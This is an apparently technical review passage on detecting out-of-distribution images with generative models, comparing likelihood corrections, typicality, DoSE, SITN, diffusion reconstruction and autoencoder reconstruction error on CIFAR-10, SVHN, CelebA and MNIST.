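A low value indicates that the input is anomalous. The training data should determine the density well for familiar inputs, so the models should agree on them. For unfamiliar inputs, the density depends more on random differences between training runs, so the variance across models should be larger.

An ensemble of five Glows trained on CIFAR-10 detected SVHN with an AUROC of 1.000 and CelebA with an AUROC of 0.997. The variance term must be responsible, since averaging the likelihoods of several Glows makes almost no difference. But the same ensemble could not detect CIFAR-10 photographs turned upside down (AUROC 0.504). ODIN, which uses a trained classifier, reached 0.842 on those photographs.

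WAIC's success on SVHN puzzled Choi and colleagues. In a simulation with Gaussian data, WAIC, like the likelihood, was highest at the centre of the distribution, so it should fail to detect an out-of-distribution input that is too close to the mode. They found that SVHN's noise vectors varied more in their distance from the origin across the five Glow models than CIFAR-10's did, and they suspected that SVHN likelihoods are very sensitive to how a model is initialised.

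This sensitivity may be particular to Glow. When Bomatter and colleagues trained five continuous flows on CIFAR-10, the variances for CIFAR-10 and SVHN overlapped heavily, and WAIC reached only 0.332. They suggest that their training method produces more stable likelihoods. Ren and colleagues had earlier obtained a WAIC result of only 0.221 with five PixelCNN++ models on FashionMNIST against MNIST. More consistent training, though usually an advantage, removes the variation between models that WAIC relies on.

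The formula also subtracts a variance from a mean, so its ranking depends on the unit of log-likelihood. Suppose five models give image A an average log-likelihood of −6,000 nats with a standard deviation of 20, and image B an average of −5,000 with a standard deviation of 50. In nats, the scores are −6,400 for A and −7,500 for B, so B ranks as more anomalous. If each image has 3,072 values, converting to bits per dimension makes the variances almost zero. The scores are then −2.82 for A and −2.35 for B, so A ranks as more anomalous.

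Xiao and colleagues' *likelihood regret* compares two fits of one model instead of several models. It applies only to VAEs, whose evidence lower bound (ELBO) is higher when the encoder proposes codes that suit the image. For each new input, the detector keeps the decoder fixed and searches for the distribution of codes q̂ that gives the highest bound:

LR(x) = ELBO(x; q̂) − ELBO(x; q)

The encoder originally outputs q. For a familiar image, q should already be close to the best choice, so the regret is small. An encoder that was not trained on house numbers should produce worse codes for them, so the regret should be larger. The regret thus isolates the encoder's error, which the ordinary ELBO combines with the density of the image.

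For the VAE trained on CIFAR-10, the regret raised the AUROC for SVHN from 0.193 to 0.875. Its AUROC stayed above 0.69 on all 14 dataset pairs, whereas every other score that Xiao and colleagues tested failed badly on at least one. Its lowest AUROCs were 0.714 for CelebA and 0.691 for LSUN, a collection of scene photographs whose textures resemble those of CIFAR-10.

The search takes several optimisation steps per image, and the whole calculation took less than 0.3 seconds on average. The decoder must stay fixed, because a model that can also adjust its decoder can fit any single image, whether or not it is in-distribution. When Xiao and colleagues optimised the decoder as well, the AUROC for SVHN fell to 0.195. Overfitting during the original training is a related problem, since it raises the regret of new in-distribution images.

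### Typicality, density of states and local dimension

If high likelihoods can be as suspicious as low ones, a detector can flag both. The typicality score of Nalisnick and colleagues measures how far the average negative log-likelihood of M inputs is from the model's entropy H:

ε̂ = | (1/M) Σₘ −log p(xₘ) − H |

For a single input, M is 1. The entropy of a neural density model has no closed form, so Nalisnick and colleagues estimate it as the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. They also tried averaging over samples from the model, as the definition of entropy suggests, but detection was markedly worse.

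To set the threshold, the user draws many batches with replacement from held-out data (a bootstrap), computes ε̂ for each, and takes a high percentile of these values, such as the 99th. The user can compute the thresholds for all batch sizes in advance.

For a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the score works almost perfectly, because the log-likelihood of the mode is 1,536 nats above the average sample's and the standard deviation is only about 39. Photographs vary much more in likelihood, so the score can miss OOD images or even give them better scores than in-distribution images. For example, if CIFAR-10 images ranged from 2 to 5 bits per dimension around an average of 3.5, and faces ranged only from 3.2 to 3.8, every face would be within 0.3 of the CIFAR-10 average, closer than many CIFAR-10 images.

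This appears to happen with CelebA. Bomatter and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.421 for typicality on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, and Kim and Yoon measured 0.363 with a different flow. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that their test may not detect a distribution whose typical set lies inside the model's, no matter how many inputs the batch contains.

*Density of states estimation* (DoSE), the method of Morningstar and colleagues, uses several statistics T₁, …, T_K instead of the likelihood alone. In physics, the density of states describes how many configurations of a system share a given value, such as an energy. DoSE likewise estimates how common each value is among the training images. It fits a one-dimensional kernel density estimate q_k to each statistic and adds up the log-densities:

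DoSE(x) = Σₖ log qₖ(Tₖ(x))

DoSE sums the log-densities of several statistics and treats an image with a low sum as anomalous. For a flow, Bomatter and colleagues use the log-likelihood and its two components, the log-density of the noise vector and the log-determinant of the Jacobian. Suppose these components are usually near −4,000 and 1,000, which gives a log-likelihood near −3,000. An image with components of −4,500 and 1,500 has the same log-likelihood, so its typicality score would be normal. DoSE can still flag it because both components are unusual.

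Morningstar and colleagues justify the method with a bound. For any density q and in-distribution inputs x from p,

P(|−log q(x) − H(p)| > ε) ≤ (KL(p‖q)² + Var[log q(x)]) / ε²

Both the divergence and the variance of the log-density must therefore be small for ordinary inputs to look typical. Maximum likelihood training reduces only the divergence. If the log-density has a standard deviation of 500 nats, the bound is uninformative for tolerances below 500 nats. The log-density of a model fitted to a few summary statistics can have a much smaller variance.

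Several statistics gave indistinguishable values of this bound, so DoSE combines the statistics instead of picking the best one. The first version adds their log-densities, which treats the statistics as independent, even though a flow's log-likelihood is exactly the sum of the other two statistics. The second version avoids this assumption by fitting a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training values of all the statistics together.

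Kamkari and colleagues, who traced the reversal to thin regions of high density, combine the likelihood with an estimate of local intrinsic dimension. Their detector flags an input if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its local dimension is low. In their example with a pancake and a needle, the second condition flags the needle because its local dimension is 1 instead of 2.

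Estimating this dimension with a flow requires the full Jacobian matrix, which has 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image. Bomatter and colleagues consider the calculation feasible for restricted architectures such as Glow but too computationally demanding for modern continuous flows.

### Signal in the Noise

Detectors can also use the noise vector z to which a flow maps an image, instead of the likelihood. The simplest check compares the length of z with √D, the typical length of a standard normal vector with D coordinates. Using this check with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, Choi and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.744 for SVHN but only 0.229 for CelebA. However, a vector can have the right length without resembling random noise.

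Bomatter and colleagues' method, *Signal in the Noise* (SITN), uses all the coordinates. It runs a continuous flow backwards to obtain z from the input x. If the flow is accurate and x is in-distribution, the coordinates of z should look like independent draws from N(0, 1). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so a single image provides a fairly large sample for a goodness-of-fit test.

The second step tests whether the coordinates follow a normal distribution. The detector sorts them in ascending order and computes the Anderson–Darling statistic:

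AD = −D − Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/D) · [ln Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(z₍D+1−i₎))]

Here z₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest coordinate and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value is below z. Like the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, AD compares a sample's distribution with a reference distribution, but it gives more weight to the tails. For two coordinates, AD is 0.36 if they are at −1 and 1, and 11.2 if both are at 3.

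This test ignores the order of the coordinates, so sorting the values of perfect noise from darkest to brightest would not change AD. The third step therefore looks for patterns. The detector computes the power spectrum of z, which gives the strength of each wave in the signal, and divides the standard deviation of these strengths by their mean. The ratio is close to 1 for independent normal noise. Repeating patterns such as stripes or checkerboards concentrate the power in a few waves and raise the ratio well above 1. Doubling every coordinate raises AD but leaves this ratio unchanged, so each test detects changes that the other misses.

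In the last step, the detector converts each statistic to a quantile, the share of calibration images with an equal or lower value, and uses the larger of the two quantiles as the image's score. An image with quantiles of 0.60 for normality and 0.98 for the spectrum scores 0.98.

A threshold of 0.95 on this score would flag more than 5 percent of in-distribution images, because either of the two statistics can exceed it. If the statistics were independent, the rate would be 1 − 0.95², or almost 10 percent. Bomatter and colleagues use one half of the calibration data to compute the quantiles and the other half to set the threshold for the combined score.

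The method needs no OOD data, second model or compressor. It also avoids the computationally intensive divergence calculation in a continuous flow's likelihood, and the two tests take negligible time compared with running the flow. But an OOD image could still map to a vector that passes both tests, because normally distributed coordinates and a flat spectrum are necessary but not sufficient for standard normal noise.

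### The corrections compared on the same flows

Bomatter and colleagues trained one continuous flow each on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA, plus four more per dataset for WAIC, and applied most of these corrections to them. They used PNG as the compressor and shrank the CelebA images to 32 × 32 pixels. The table gives the AUROC for each pair, with the training dataset first:

| Datasets | Likelihood | WAIC | Complexity | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
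|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.105 | 0.332 | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.496 | 0.450 | 0.615 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.745 | 0.729 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN, CelebA | 0.999 | 0.736 | 0.884 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.609 | 0.224 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 0.179 | 0.449 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

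SITN was best or nearly best on every pair. But with CIFAR-10 as the training data, it ranked a random CelebA face as more anomalous than a random CIFAR-10 photograph only 67 percent of the time (an AUROC of 0.67). A detector with this AUROC would either miss most of the faces or raise many false alarms.

Corrections can make detection worse when the likelihood already works. In the SVHN rows, complexity correction lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.980 to 0.729, and WAIC caused a similar drop. A user who doesn't know what kind of OOD data to expect cannot decide in advance whether to apply these corrections.

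Kim and Yoon's experiments with ResFlow agree with some of these results. Their PNG-corrected score reached 0.794 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, close to the 0.782 in the table. But for a model trained on CelebA and tested on SVHN, they obtained 0.800, whereas Bomatter and colleagues obtained 0.077, much worse than guessing. The same correction with the same compressor can therefore succeed or fail on the same pair of datasets. The two groups used different flows and may have prepared the CelebA images differently.

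Bomatter and colleagues also altered the CIFAR-10 test images in 19 ways, such as blurring them or adding snow. The average AUROC across these changes was 0.59 for the likelihood, 0.69 for typicality, 0.78 for DoSE and 0.85 for SITN. SITN detected JPEG compression far better than DoSE did (0.97 against 0.65) but detected altered contrast less well (0.60 against 0.70).

The images rated most anomalous explain some of the errors. In the test of CIFAR-10 against SVHN, typicality and DoSE gave this rating mainly to simple CIFAR-10 pictures, because these have unusually high likelihoods. Most of the 150 images that SITN rated most anomalous were SVHN house numbers.

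SITN has its own difficulty with plain backgrounds. The flow did not turn large patches of one colour into normal noise, even in CIFAR-10 images. The patches remained visible in the noise vector, so the normality test flagged those images. Bomatter and colleagues think the network's U-Net architecture is the likely cause. The problem could be more serious for product photographs or medical scans, where plain backgrounds are common. Many calibration images would then have high AD values, and an OOD image would need an even higher one to stand out.

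### Adding noise before scoring

Kim and Yoon's correction changes the input instead of the score. It builds on their finding that adding noise to SVHN images removes the images' advantage in likelihood. For noise with standard deviation σ added to OOD data from q, they prove that the average log-likelihood of in-distribution data exceeds that of the noisy OOD data by at least

(D/2) · log(e^(2H(q)/D) + 2πeσ²) − H(p) − KL(p‖p_θ)

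where p_θ is the fitted model. The first term grows with σ, so enough noise guarantees the right order on average. But a detector cannot add noise only to OOD images, because it does not yet know which ones they are.

Semantic proportional entropy manipulation (SPEM) adds more noise to images that are less similar to the training data. It extracts features with a network pretrained on ImageNet and finds the highest cosine similarity λ between the new image's features and those of any in-distribution training image. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation (1 − λ)α, where α is 0.4 in most experiments, and scores the noisy image with the flow. With α at 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.02 for an image with a similarity of 0.95 and 0.12 for one with a similarity of 0.70.

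For ResFlow trained on CIFAR-10, SPEM raised the AUROC from 0.026 to 0.992 for SVHN and from 0.635 to 0.983 for CelebA. But the similarity λ reached 0.995 and 0.989 without any density model. Kim and Yoon do not claim that SPEM is better than λ. They also tried a version that discards the image and gives the flow only the noise, which reached 0.994 and 0.988. In that version, the likelihood can only reflect the amount of added noise, which λ determines.

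To test whether the flow contributes anything, Kim and Yoon replaced λ with random values that separated in-distribution from OOD images only moderately, with an AUROC of about 0.76. For a flow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, SPEM raised this to 0.816, so the flow adds information when the similarity is poor. However, the flow's likelihood without added noise had an AUROC of 0.997 on this pair, so the correction made detection much worse.

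SPEM's high scores are thus mainly evidence that the pretrained features are useful. The features come from a network trained on a large labelled collection of photographs, which the other corrections did not use. A user with such a network could skip the density model and compare features directly, if the network suits the data.

### Diffusion paths and the resizing artefact

DiffPath, which Heng, Thiery and Soh introduced in 2024, measures how fast an image changes along the path a diffusion model takes between the image and its noise, and how sharply that path curves. Two images can take different paths even if they end in similar noise.

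According to Bomatter and colleagues, DiffPath relies on diffusion models mapping even OOD images approximately to standard normal noise. SITN instead relies on OOD images mapping to noise with detectable irregularities. Both assumptions can hold, because a vector can be close to normal noise by a rough measure while a test on 3,072 coordinates still detects small deviations.

DiffPath's results on CIFAR-10 against CelebA show how much a detector's apparent performance can depend on how the images are prepared. CelebA images are much larger than CIFAR-10 images, so researchers have to resize one set before a model can process both. When Heng and colleagues enlarged the smaller images, DiffPath had an AUROC of 0.999. When they shrank the larger ones, it fell to 0.502, no better than guessing.

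Enlarging an image adds no detail, and it usually blurs the image because the new pixels are blends of their neighbours. If only one of the datasets is enlarged, a detector can separate them by sharpness without responding to what the images show. To avoid the blur, Bomatter and colleagues shrank the larger images in their own comparison.

Other steps in preparing the data can leave similar clues. To test models trained on CIFAR-10, Serrà and colleagues enlarged MNIST and FashionMNIST images from 28 × 28 to 32 × 32 pixels and copied their single grey channel into all three colour channels. Their corrected score detected both datasets with an AUROC of 1.000. The digits and clothes look different from CIFAR-10 photographs, but the three identical colour channels would also distinguish them.

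## How does reconstruction error become a detector?

A reconstruction-based detector works without a likelihood by assuming that a model trained to compress and rebuild in-distribution data will rebuild other data badly. The reasoning is that compression forces the model to rely on regularities in its training data. If temperature and pressure in a chemical plant always rise and fall together, a single number can store both. But that number cannot also represent a reading with high temperature and low pressure, so the rebuilt values will be wrong.

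### Residuals in principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA), which Rabanser and colleagues used to compress images before a batch test, is also the simplest model of this kind. If the rows of a matrix W are the k directions it keeps and the data have mean zero, the rebuilt input and its squared error are

x̂ = WᵀWx and Q(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

In the earlier example, where brightness and contrast had a correlation of 0.8, the first component runs along the diagonal through (1, 1). The data have a variance of 1.8 along this diagonal and 0.2 perpendicular to it. With one component, PCA rebuilds (2, 2) exactly, so Q is 0. It rebuilds (1, −1) as (0, 0), so Q is 2. If the data are Gaussian, 5 percent of in-distribution images have a Q above 0.77. With that threshold, the detector accepts (2, 2) and flags (1, −1), as the density-based detector did.

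However, Q is also 0 for the point (10, 10), which is far from all the training data. MacGregor and Kourti (1995), in *Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes*, therefore recommend using Q together with a second statistic, T², which adds up the squared coordinates along the kept components, each divided by that component's variance. The point (10, 10) has a T² of 111, compared with an average of 1 for in-distribution images. Q only detects departures from the usual relationships between the measurements, so T² is used to detect extreme values that fit those relationships.

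Engineers used such residuals long before deep learning. In 1979, Jackson and Mudholkar proposed tests for the residuals of a single observation and for those of a group, so the same model could check one input or a batch. Their tests assume the covariance matrix is known, an assumption they considered reasonable for many quality-control applications.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder replaces the matrix W with two neural networks, an encoder f that produces the code and a decoder g that rebuilds the input from it. Training minimises

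(1/n) · Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − g(f(xᵢ))‖² + R

where R stands for any additional penalty on the networks. After training, the detector flags an input when

s(x) = ‖x − g(f(x))‖² > τ

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) explains that if the encoder and decoder are both linear and there is no penalty, the best autoencoder finds the same subspace as PCA. Nonlinear networks can also fit curves. If the data lie on a half circle, the encoder can store each point as an angle and the decoder can rebuild it exactly, whereas a single PCA component misses most of the points.

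For a false positive rate of 5 percent, the user sets τ at the 95th percentile of the errors on a calibration set. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) applies a similar rule to reinforcement learning from recorded data, where it flags unfamiliar states and actions that come up while training a policy (a rule for choosing actions). It sets the thresholds at a percentile of the errors on the recorded training data instead of a separate calibration set. This avoids holding out data, but a model usually reconstructs its training examples better than new ones, so the false positive rate may be higher than intended.

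### The width of the bottleneck

With no limit on what the code can hold, the networks can minimise the loss by copying every input. The error would then be zero for OOD inputs too. The brightness and contrast example shows the effect of the code's size on the squared error:

| Components kept | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, PCA gives useful scores only when it keeps one component. With no components, it rebuilds every image as the average image, so the ordinary point (2, 2) gets the highest score. With two, it reproduces every image exactly, so every score is zero.

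Errors on held-out in-distribution data can't be used to choose the bottleneck size, because they usually keep falling as the bottleneck gets larger. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, varied the bottleneck of several detectors and found no setting that worked well on all their dataset pairs. One detector was an autoencoder that rebuilds inputs from a limited memory of learned patterns. A deeper version with a larger memory raised the AUROC from 0.569 to 0.915 for FashionMNIST against MNIST, but lowered it from 0.986 to 0.893 for SVHN against CIFAR-10.

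There are other ways to prevent copying. A sparse autoencoder may have a long code, but a penalty keeps most of its entries near zero. A denoising autoencoder receives a noisy input and has to rebuild the clean one. With these methods, the designer chooses a penalty or noise level instead of a code length.

A normalizing flow has no bottleneck, and in theory it reconstructs every input exactly. In practice, rounding errors accumulate. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022) expect these errors to be larger for OOD inputs. To increase the difference, they change the length of the noise vector z before mapping it back to an image. The change grows with the square of the gap between the vector's length and its typical value, √D. A vector of typical length therefore barely changes, while one of unusual length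 produces a larger reconstruction error.

### When squared error is a log-likelihood

Squared error corresponds to a log-likelihood if the decoder describes each input as its output x̂ plus independent Gaussian noise with the same fixed variance σ² in every dimension. For an input with D values,

log p(x|z) = −‖x − x̂‖² / (2σ²) − (D/2) · log(2πσ²)

The last term is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by squared error gives the reverse of ranking them by this log-likelihood. This no longer holds if the variance differs between pixels or inputs.

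But p(x|z) is the density of the input given one particular code, and the encoder chose that code after receiving the input. The density of the input itself averages over all codes, weighted by how common they are:

p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz

An ordinary autoencoder has no p(z), so it doesn't define this density at all. A probabilistic version of PCA does, and in the two-dimensional example its log-density is

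log p(x) = −1.33 − ½ · (T² + Q/0.2)

Reconstruction error supplies only the Q term. For the input (10, 10), Q is zero, but T² lowers the log-density by about 56 nats. Reconstruction error therefore measures how far an input is from the inputs the model can rebuild, while the density also depends on how common the input's code is.

### The reconstruction probability

*Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability* (An and Cho, 2015) replaces the squared error with a score from a variational autoencoder (VAE). For each input, the encoder gives the mean and variance of a distribution over codes. The detector draws several codes from this distribution, and for each code the decoder gives a mean and a variance for every pixel. The detector then averages the density of the original input under these decoded distributions and flags the input if the average is low.

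The predicted variances reduce the penalty for errors where the data are hard to predict. If a pixel is 0.2 away from its predicted mean, the squared-error term is 8 nats when the predicted standard deviation is 0.05 but only 0.5 nats when it is 0.2. An ordinary autoencoder would penalize both errors equally.

An and Cho describe the score as an estimate of E_q[log p(x|z)], the first term of the evidence lower bound. Their pseudo-code averages the densities before taking any logarithm, which can produce a different ranking. In either form, the score omits the second term of the bound, the penalty for codes far from the prior distribution p(z). Suppose the decoder rebuilds an input perfectly, but one entry of its code has mean 10 and variance 1, while the prior has mean 0 and variance 1. The full bound subtracts a penalty of 50 nats for this, which the reconstruction probability leaves out.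 The omitted penalty has much the same role as T² in PCA.

For continuous data, the reconstruction probability is a density, which can exceed 1. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, for example, has a density of about 8 at its mean. Densities also change with the units of measurement. An and Cho argue that the score makes thresholds objective because a 1 percent probability means the same for any data, but this doesn't apply to densities, so the user still has to calibrate the threshold.

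In their main experiment, An and Cho left out one MNIST digit at a time, trained on the other nine and tested whether the detector flagged the missing digit as anomalous. Averaged over the ten digits, the AUROC was 0.73 for the VAE, 0.69 for a denoising autoencoder and 0.59 for PCA. All three did much worse than guessing when the missing digit was 1. When both were trained only on normal network connections, the VAE clearly beat the autoencoder on one of four kinds of attack, and the two were almost equal on the others. The networks had different architectures, so the new score may not account for all of the improvement.

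### Noise as an adjustable bottleneck

With a diffusion model, Graham and colleagues avoided having to choose one bottleneck before training. To test an image x, their detector first adds noise at level t:

x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε

Here ε is standard normal noise and a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the level rises. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the detector compares the result with the original.

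If a_t is 0.9, the noisy image is 0.95x + 0.32ε, and most of the original survives. If a_t is 0.1, the noisy image is 0.32x + 0.95ε, and the model has to fill in most of the detail from what it learned in training. At the highest noise level, nothing of the original is left, and the model generates an unrelated image. The noise level therefore limits how much information about the input reaches the model, as the length of the code does in an autoencoder, but the user can change the noise level without training another model.

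Graham and colleagues rebuilt each image from 100 noise levels. With a model trained on SVHN, the rebuilt house numbers still resembled the originals up to about level 500 or 600 out of 1,000. Rebuilt OOD images began to look different at about level 100 and barely resembled the originals by level 400. Intermediate levels therefore separated the datasets best, but the useful range may differ for other data.

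They measured each difference by mean squared error and by LPIPS, a distance between the features that a pretrained image network extracts from the two images. This gave 200 measurements per image. They converted each measurement to a Z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for in-distribution validation images, and averaged the Z-scores.

The table gives some of their 2022 AUROCs, including those for density of states estimation (DoSE), the strongest density-based competitor. The single-level detector is their modified version of the earlier AnoDDPM method and uses only squared error.

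| Training data, OOD data | Autoencoder | One noise level | 100 noise levels | DoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.032 | 0.378 | 0.979 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.753 | 0.602 | 0.685 | 0.546 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 0.421 | 0.802 | 0.990 | 0.849 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.994 | 0.904 | 0.990 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 0.750 | 0.918 | 0.974 | 0.981 |

Using many noise levels accounts for only part of the improvement. When Graham and colleagues used squared error alone with all 100 levels, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.402, barely above the result for one level. With LPIPS alone, it was 0.985. On CIFAR-10 against CelebA, squared error did better, at 0.703 compared with 0.505 for LPIPS. They combined the two distances because neither was reliable alone.

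Rebuilding an image from 100 levels took 5,050 evaluations of the network, even with a fast sampling method. With 13 levels, it took 637, and the average AUROC fell by only 0.015.

A variant that needs less computation removes all the noise in a single step. *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models* (2024) applies this variant to satellite photographs and averages the error over several random noise vectors. Diffusion models generate overall structure at high noise levels and fill in fine detail at low ones. The paper uses low noise levels because the in-distribution and OOD images are all satellite photographs, so the useful differences should be in the fine detail.

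### Masks instead of noise

*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduces Lift, Map, Detect (LMD), which hides part of the image instead of adding noise to all of it. LMD divides the image into an 8 × 8 grid, masks half the squares in a checkerboard pattern and fills them in with a diffusion model. It repeats this ten times, swapping the masked and visible squares each time. The score is the median LPIPS distance between the original and the reconstructions.

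The size of the masked patches now acts as the bottleneck. For MNIST against KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, a 16 × 16 grid gave an AUROC of 0.997 and a 4 × 4 grid gave 0.923. Masking one large square in the centre gave 0.479, because this hid too much for the model to rebuild even the MNIST digits.

The distance measure mattered even more here than in Graham and colleagues' experiments. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, LMD reached 0.992 with LPIPS but only 0.155 with squared error. LPIPS uses a pretrained network, which has learned about images from data other than the in-distribution set. These results therefore don't show that a diffusion model's pixel errors are enough to detect OOD images.

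### Results from 2025 and 2026

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, compared these detectors with newer ones on all 12 pairs of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA. The table gives the average AUROC and the time per image on an A100 graphics processor:

| Detector | Average AUROC | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| LMD, inpainting | 0.771 | 190.85 |
| Graham and colleagues' method | 0.817 | 3.62 |
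| EigenScore | 0.838 | 9.48 |
| DUO | 0.897 | 0.28 |

Graham and colleagues' method was still competitive, with an AUROC of 0.944 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. LMD reached 0.821 on this pair, far below the 0.992 reported in its original paper.

DUO uses a second score alongside reconstruction error because a diffusion model can sometimes rebuild OOD images as well as familiar ones. To compute this score, DUO changes the noisy input slightly in 32 random directions and measures how strongly the network's internal features respond. It then standardises both scores and takes their weighted average, using only in-distribution data to set the scaling and the weights. DUO was much better than the older methods on average, but for a model trained on CIFAR-100, its AUROC was only 0.544 on CelebA and 0.657 on CIFAR-10.

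Other recent methods, such as DiffPath, use the process that turns an image into noise instead of reconstructing the image, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025). They avoid the repeated denoising that made the early diffusion detectors slow.

### Error maps and the user's choices

Training an autoencoder requires no labels and no examples of faults. The reconstruction error is a sum over pixels or sensors, so the user can see where an input differs from its rebuilt version. In a photograph of a product, the largest errors may mark a scratch. In factory sensor data, they may point to a broken relationship between sensors, even if each reading looks normal on its own.

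Such maps can also show errors at working sensors. Suppose three sensors measure the same temperature, and PCA keeps the one component in which they move together. If the third sensor reads 3 degrees too high, the deviations are (0, 0, 3), and PCA rebuilds them as (1, 1, 1). The errors are −1, −1 and 2, so a third of the total squared error falls on the two working sensors. *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (2019) attributes the error to individual features with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. *Estimation of Dimensions Contributing to Detected Anomalies with Variational Autoencoders* (2018) addresses the same problem for VAEs.

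DataEval's *Out of distribution data*, the guide to a current Python library, illustrates the choices a user has to make. The first choice is the model, which also determines the score:

| Model | Score | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Mean squared error | Cracks, noise and other structural defects |
| VAE | Evidence lower bound | Subtle statistical shifts |
| Either one with a Gaussian mixture on the codes | Reconstruction error combined with the density of the code | Data with distinct groups, such as day and night images |

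These recommendations are rules of thumb. The mixture version captures some of what reconstruction error misses, because an input with an unusual code can get a high score even if the decoder rebuilds it well. The user has to choose how to weight the two parts (equally by default) and whether to combine them as standardised scores or as percentiles.

The user also chooses whether to compute one score per input or one per feature. The per-feature scores form the error map. If good pretrained features are available, or there are too few reference images to train a network, DataEval recommends measuring the distance to the nearest reference examples instead. That method requires no training, but it must store the reference features and can't show which part of an input is unusual.

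## When do autoencoders rebuild inputs they should flag?

A reconstruction-based detector misses any unusual input that its model rebuilds well. Training does little to prevent this, because it only minimizes errors on in-distribution data and sets no lower limit on errors elsewhere. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove that for linear models, some inputs arbitrarily far from all the training data have zero reconstruction error.

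### The proof for linear models

PCA rebuilds a centred input x as WᵀWx. The rows of W have length one and are at right angles to each other, so WWᵀ is the identity matrix. Take any code c and let a = Wᵀc, which is a point on the plane that PCA has fitted. Then

WᵀWa = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)c = Wᵀc = a

PCA therefore rebuilds the input a exactly. The code c can have any magnitude, so a can lie on the plane far from every training example and still have zero error.

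The same holds for a linear autoencoder. At its optimum, the encoder multiplies by CW and the decoder by WᵀC⁻¹, where C is some invertible matrix, so their product is again WᵀW. Adding bias terms doesn't help, since they only centre the data.

Suppose the training data lie close to the diagonal through (1, 1), and the model keeps only that direction. It rebuilds the ordinary point (1.0, 1.2) as (1.1, 1.1), with a mean squared error of 0.01, and rebuilds (100, 100) exactly. Any error threshold that accepts the ordinary point therefore also accepts the extreme one. The T² statistic would flag the extreme point.

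### ReLU and sigmoid networks

Most modern autoencoders use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. Such a network is linear wherever no unit switches on or off. Bouman and Heskes point out that only a few units are active at the edge of the data, and units may stop switching beyond it. If so, the network is a single linear map there, and inputs along certain directions can keep a low reconstruction error.

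The encoder and decoder may not match perfectly far from the training data, so the error can grow slowly instead of staying at zero. If the network shrinks everything on the diagonal by 1 percent, (10, 10) has an error of 0.01, the same as the ordinary point above, and (100, 100) has an error of 1. When Bouman and Heskes trained a small ReLU network on 100 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian, it rebuilt points in an area well outside the data more accurately than points in much of the area the data occupied.

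Sigmoid units level off for large positive and negative inputs, so the network can't rebuild inputs far from the training data, and the error rises. With two clusters of training data, however, Bouman and Heskes found a band of low error between them, where the sigmoids that rebuild the two clusters mix. Errors in this band were lower than for many, but not all, training points. Sigmoids also make deep networks hard to train, because the gradients become very small.

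### Searching for blind spots on MNIST

Bouman and Heskes tested for the same failure on images by training a convolutional autoencoder on the digits 4, 5 and 7. Its code had only two numbers, so they could search the whole code space on a grid. They decoded each grid point into an image, ran that image through the autoencoder and measured the reconstruction error. One image from outside the region of the training codes shared some features with the training digits but was not a digit. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47.

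An autoencoder trained on the digits 0 and 1 had a blind spot where the two classes meet. The image there was a mixture of both digits, but its reconstruction error was only 0.022, compared with 1.61 for the best-rebuilt training image. Another low-error area, at the edge of the ones, decoded to a steeply slanted 1. This generalisation is harmless, and a user would probably want the detector to accept it.

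Whether the failure occurred depended on the random seed and on which digits counted as normal. In some runs, the low-error regions disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. Bouman and Heskes consider this unpredictability a danger in itself, because a user without OOD examples can't tell whether a particular network will fail.

The comparison between 0.014 and 8.47 also exaggerates the problem somewhat. The constructed image came out of the decoder, so the decoder can reproduce all of it, whereas a real digit has details of stroke and thickness that two numbers can't encode. The search shows that the detector misses some OOD inputs, which matters if someone might choose inputs to evade it, but it doesn't measure how often the detector misses ordinary OOD data.

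Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues supply that measurement in a September 2026 reply, *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* They rebuilt the same autoencoder and tested it on the seven digits it had not seen. The AUROC was 0.866, and it rose to 0.893 when the code had nine numbers. So the detector that accepts a constructed non-digit still ranks most ordinary OOD digits correctly.

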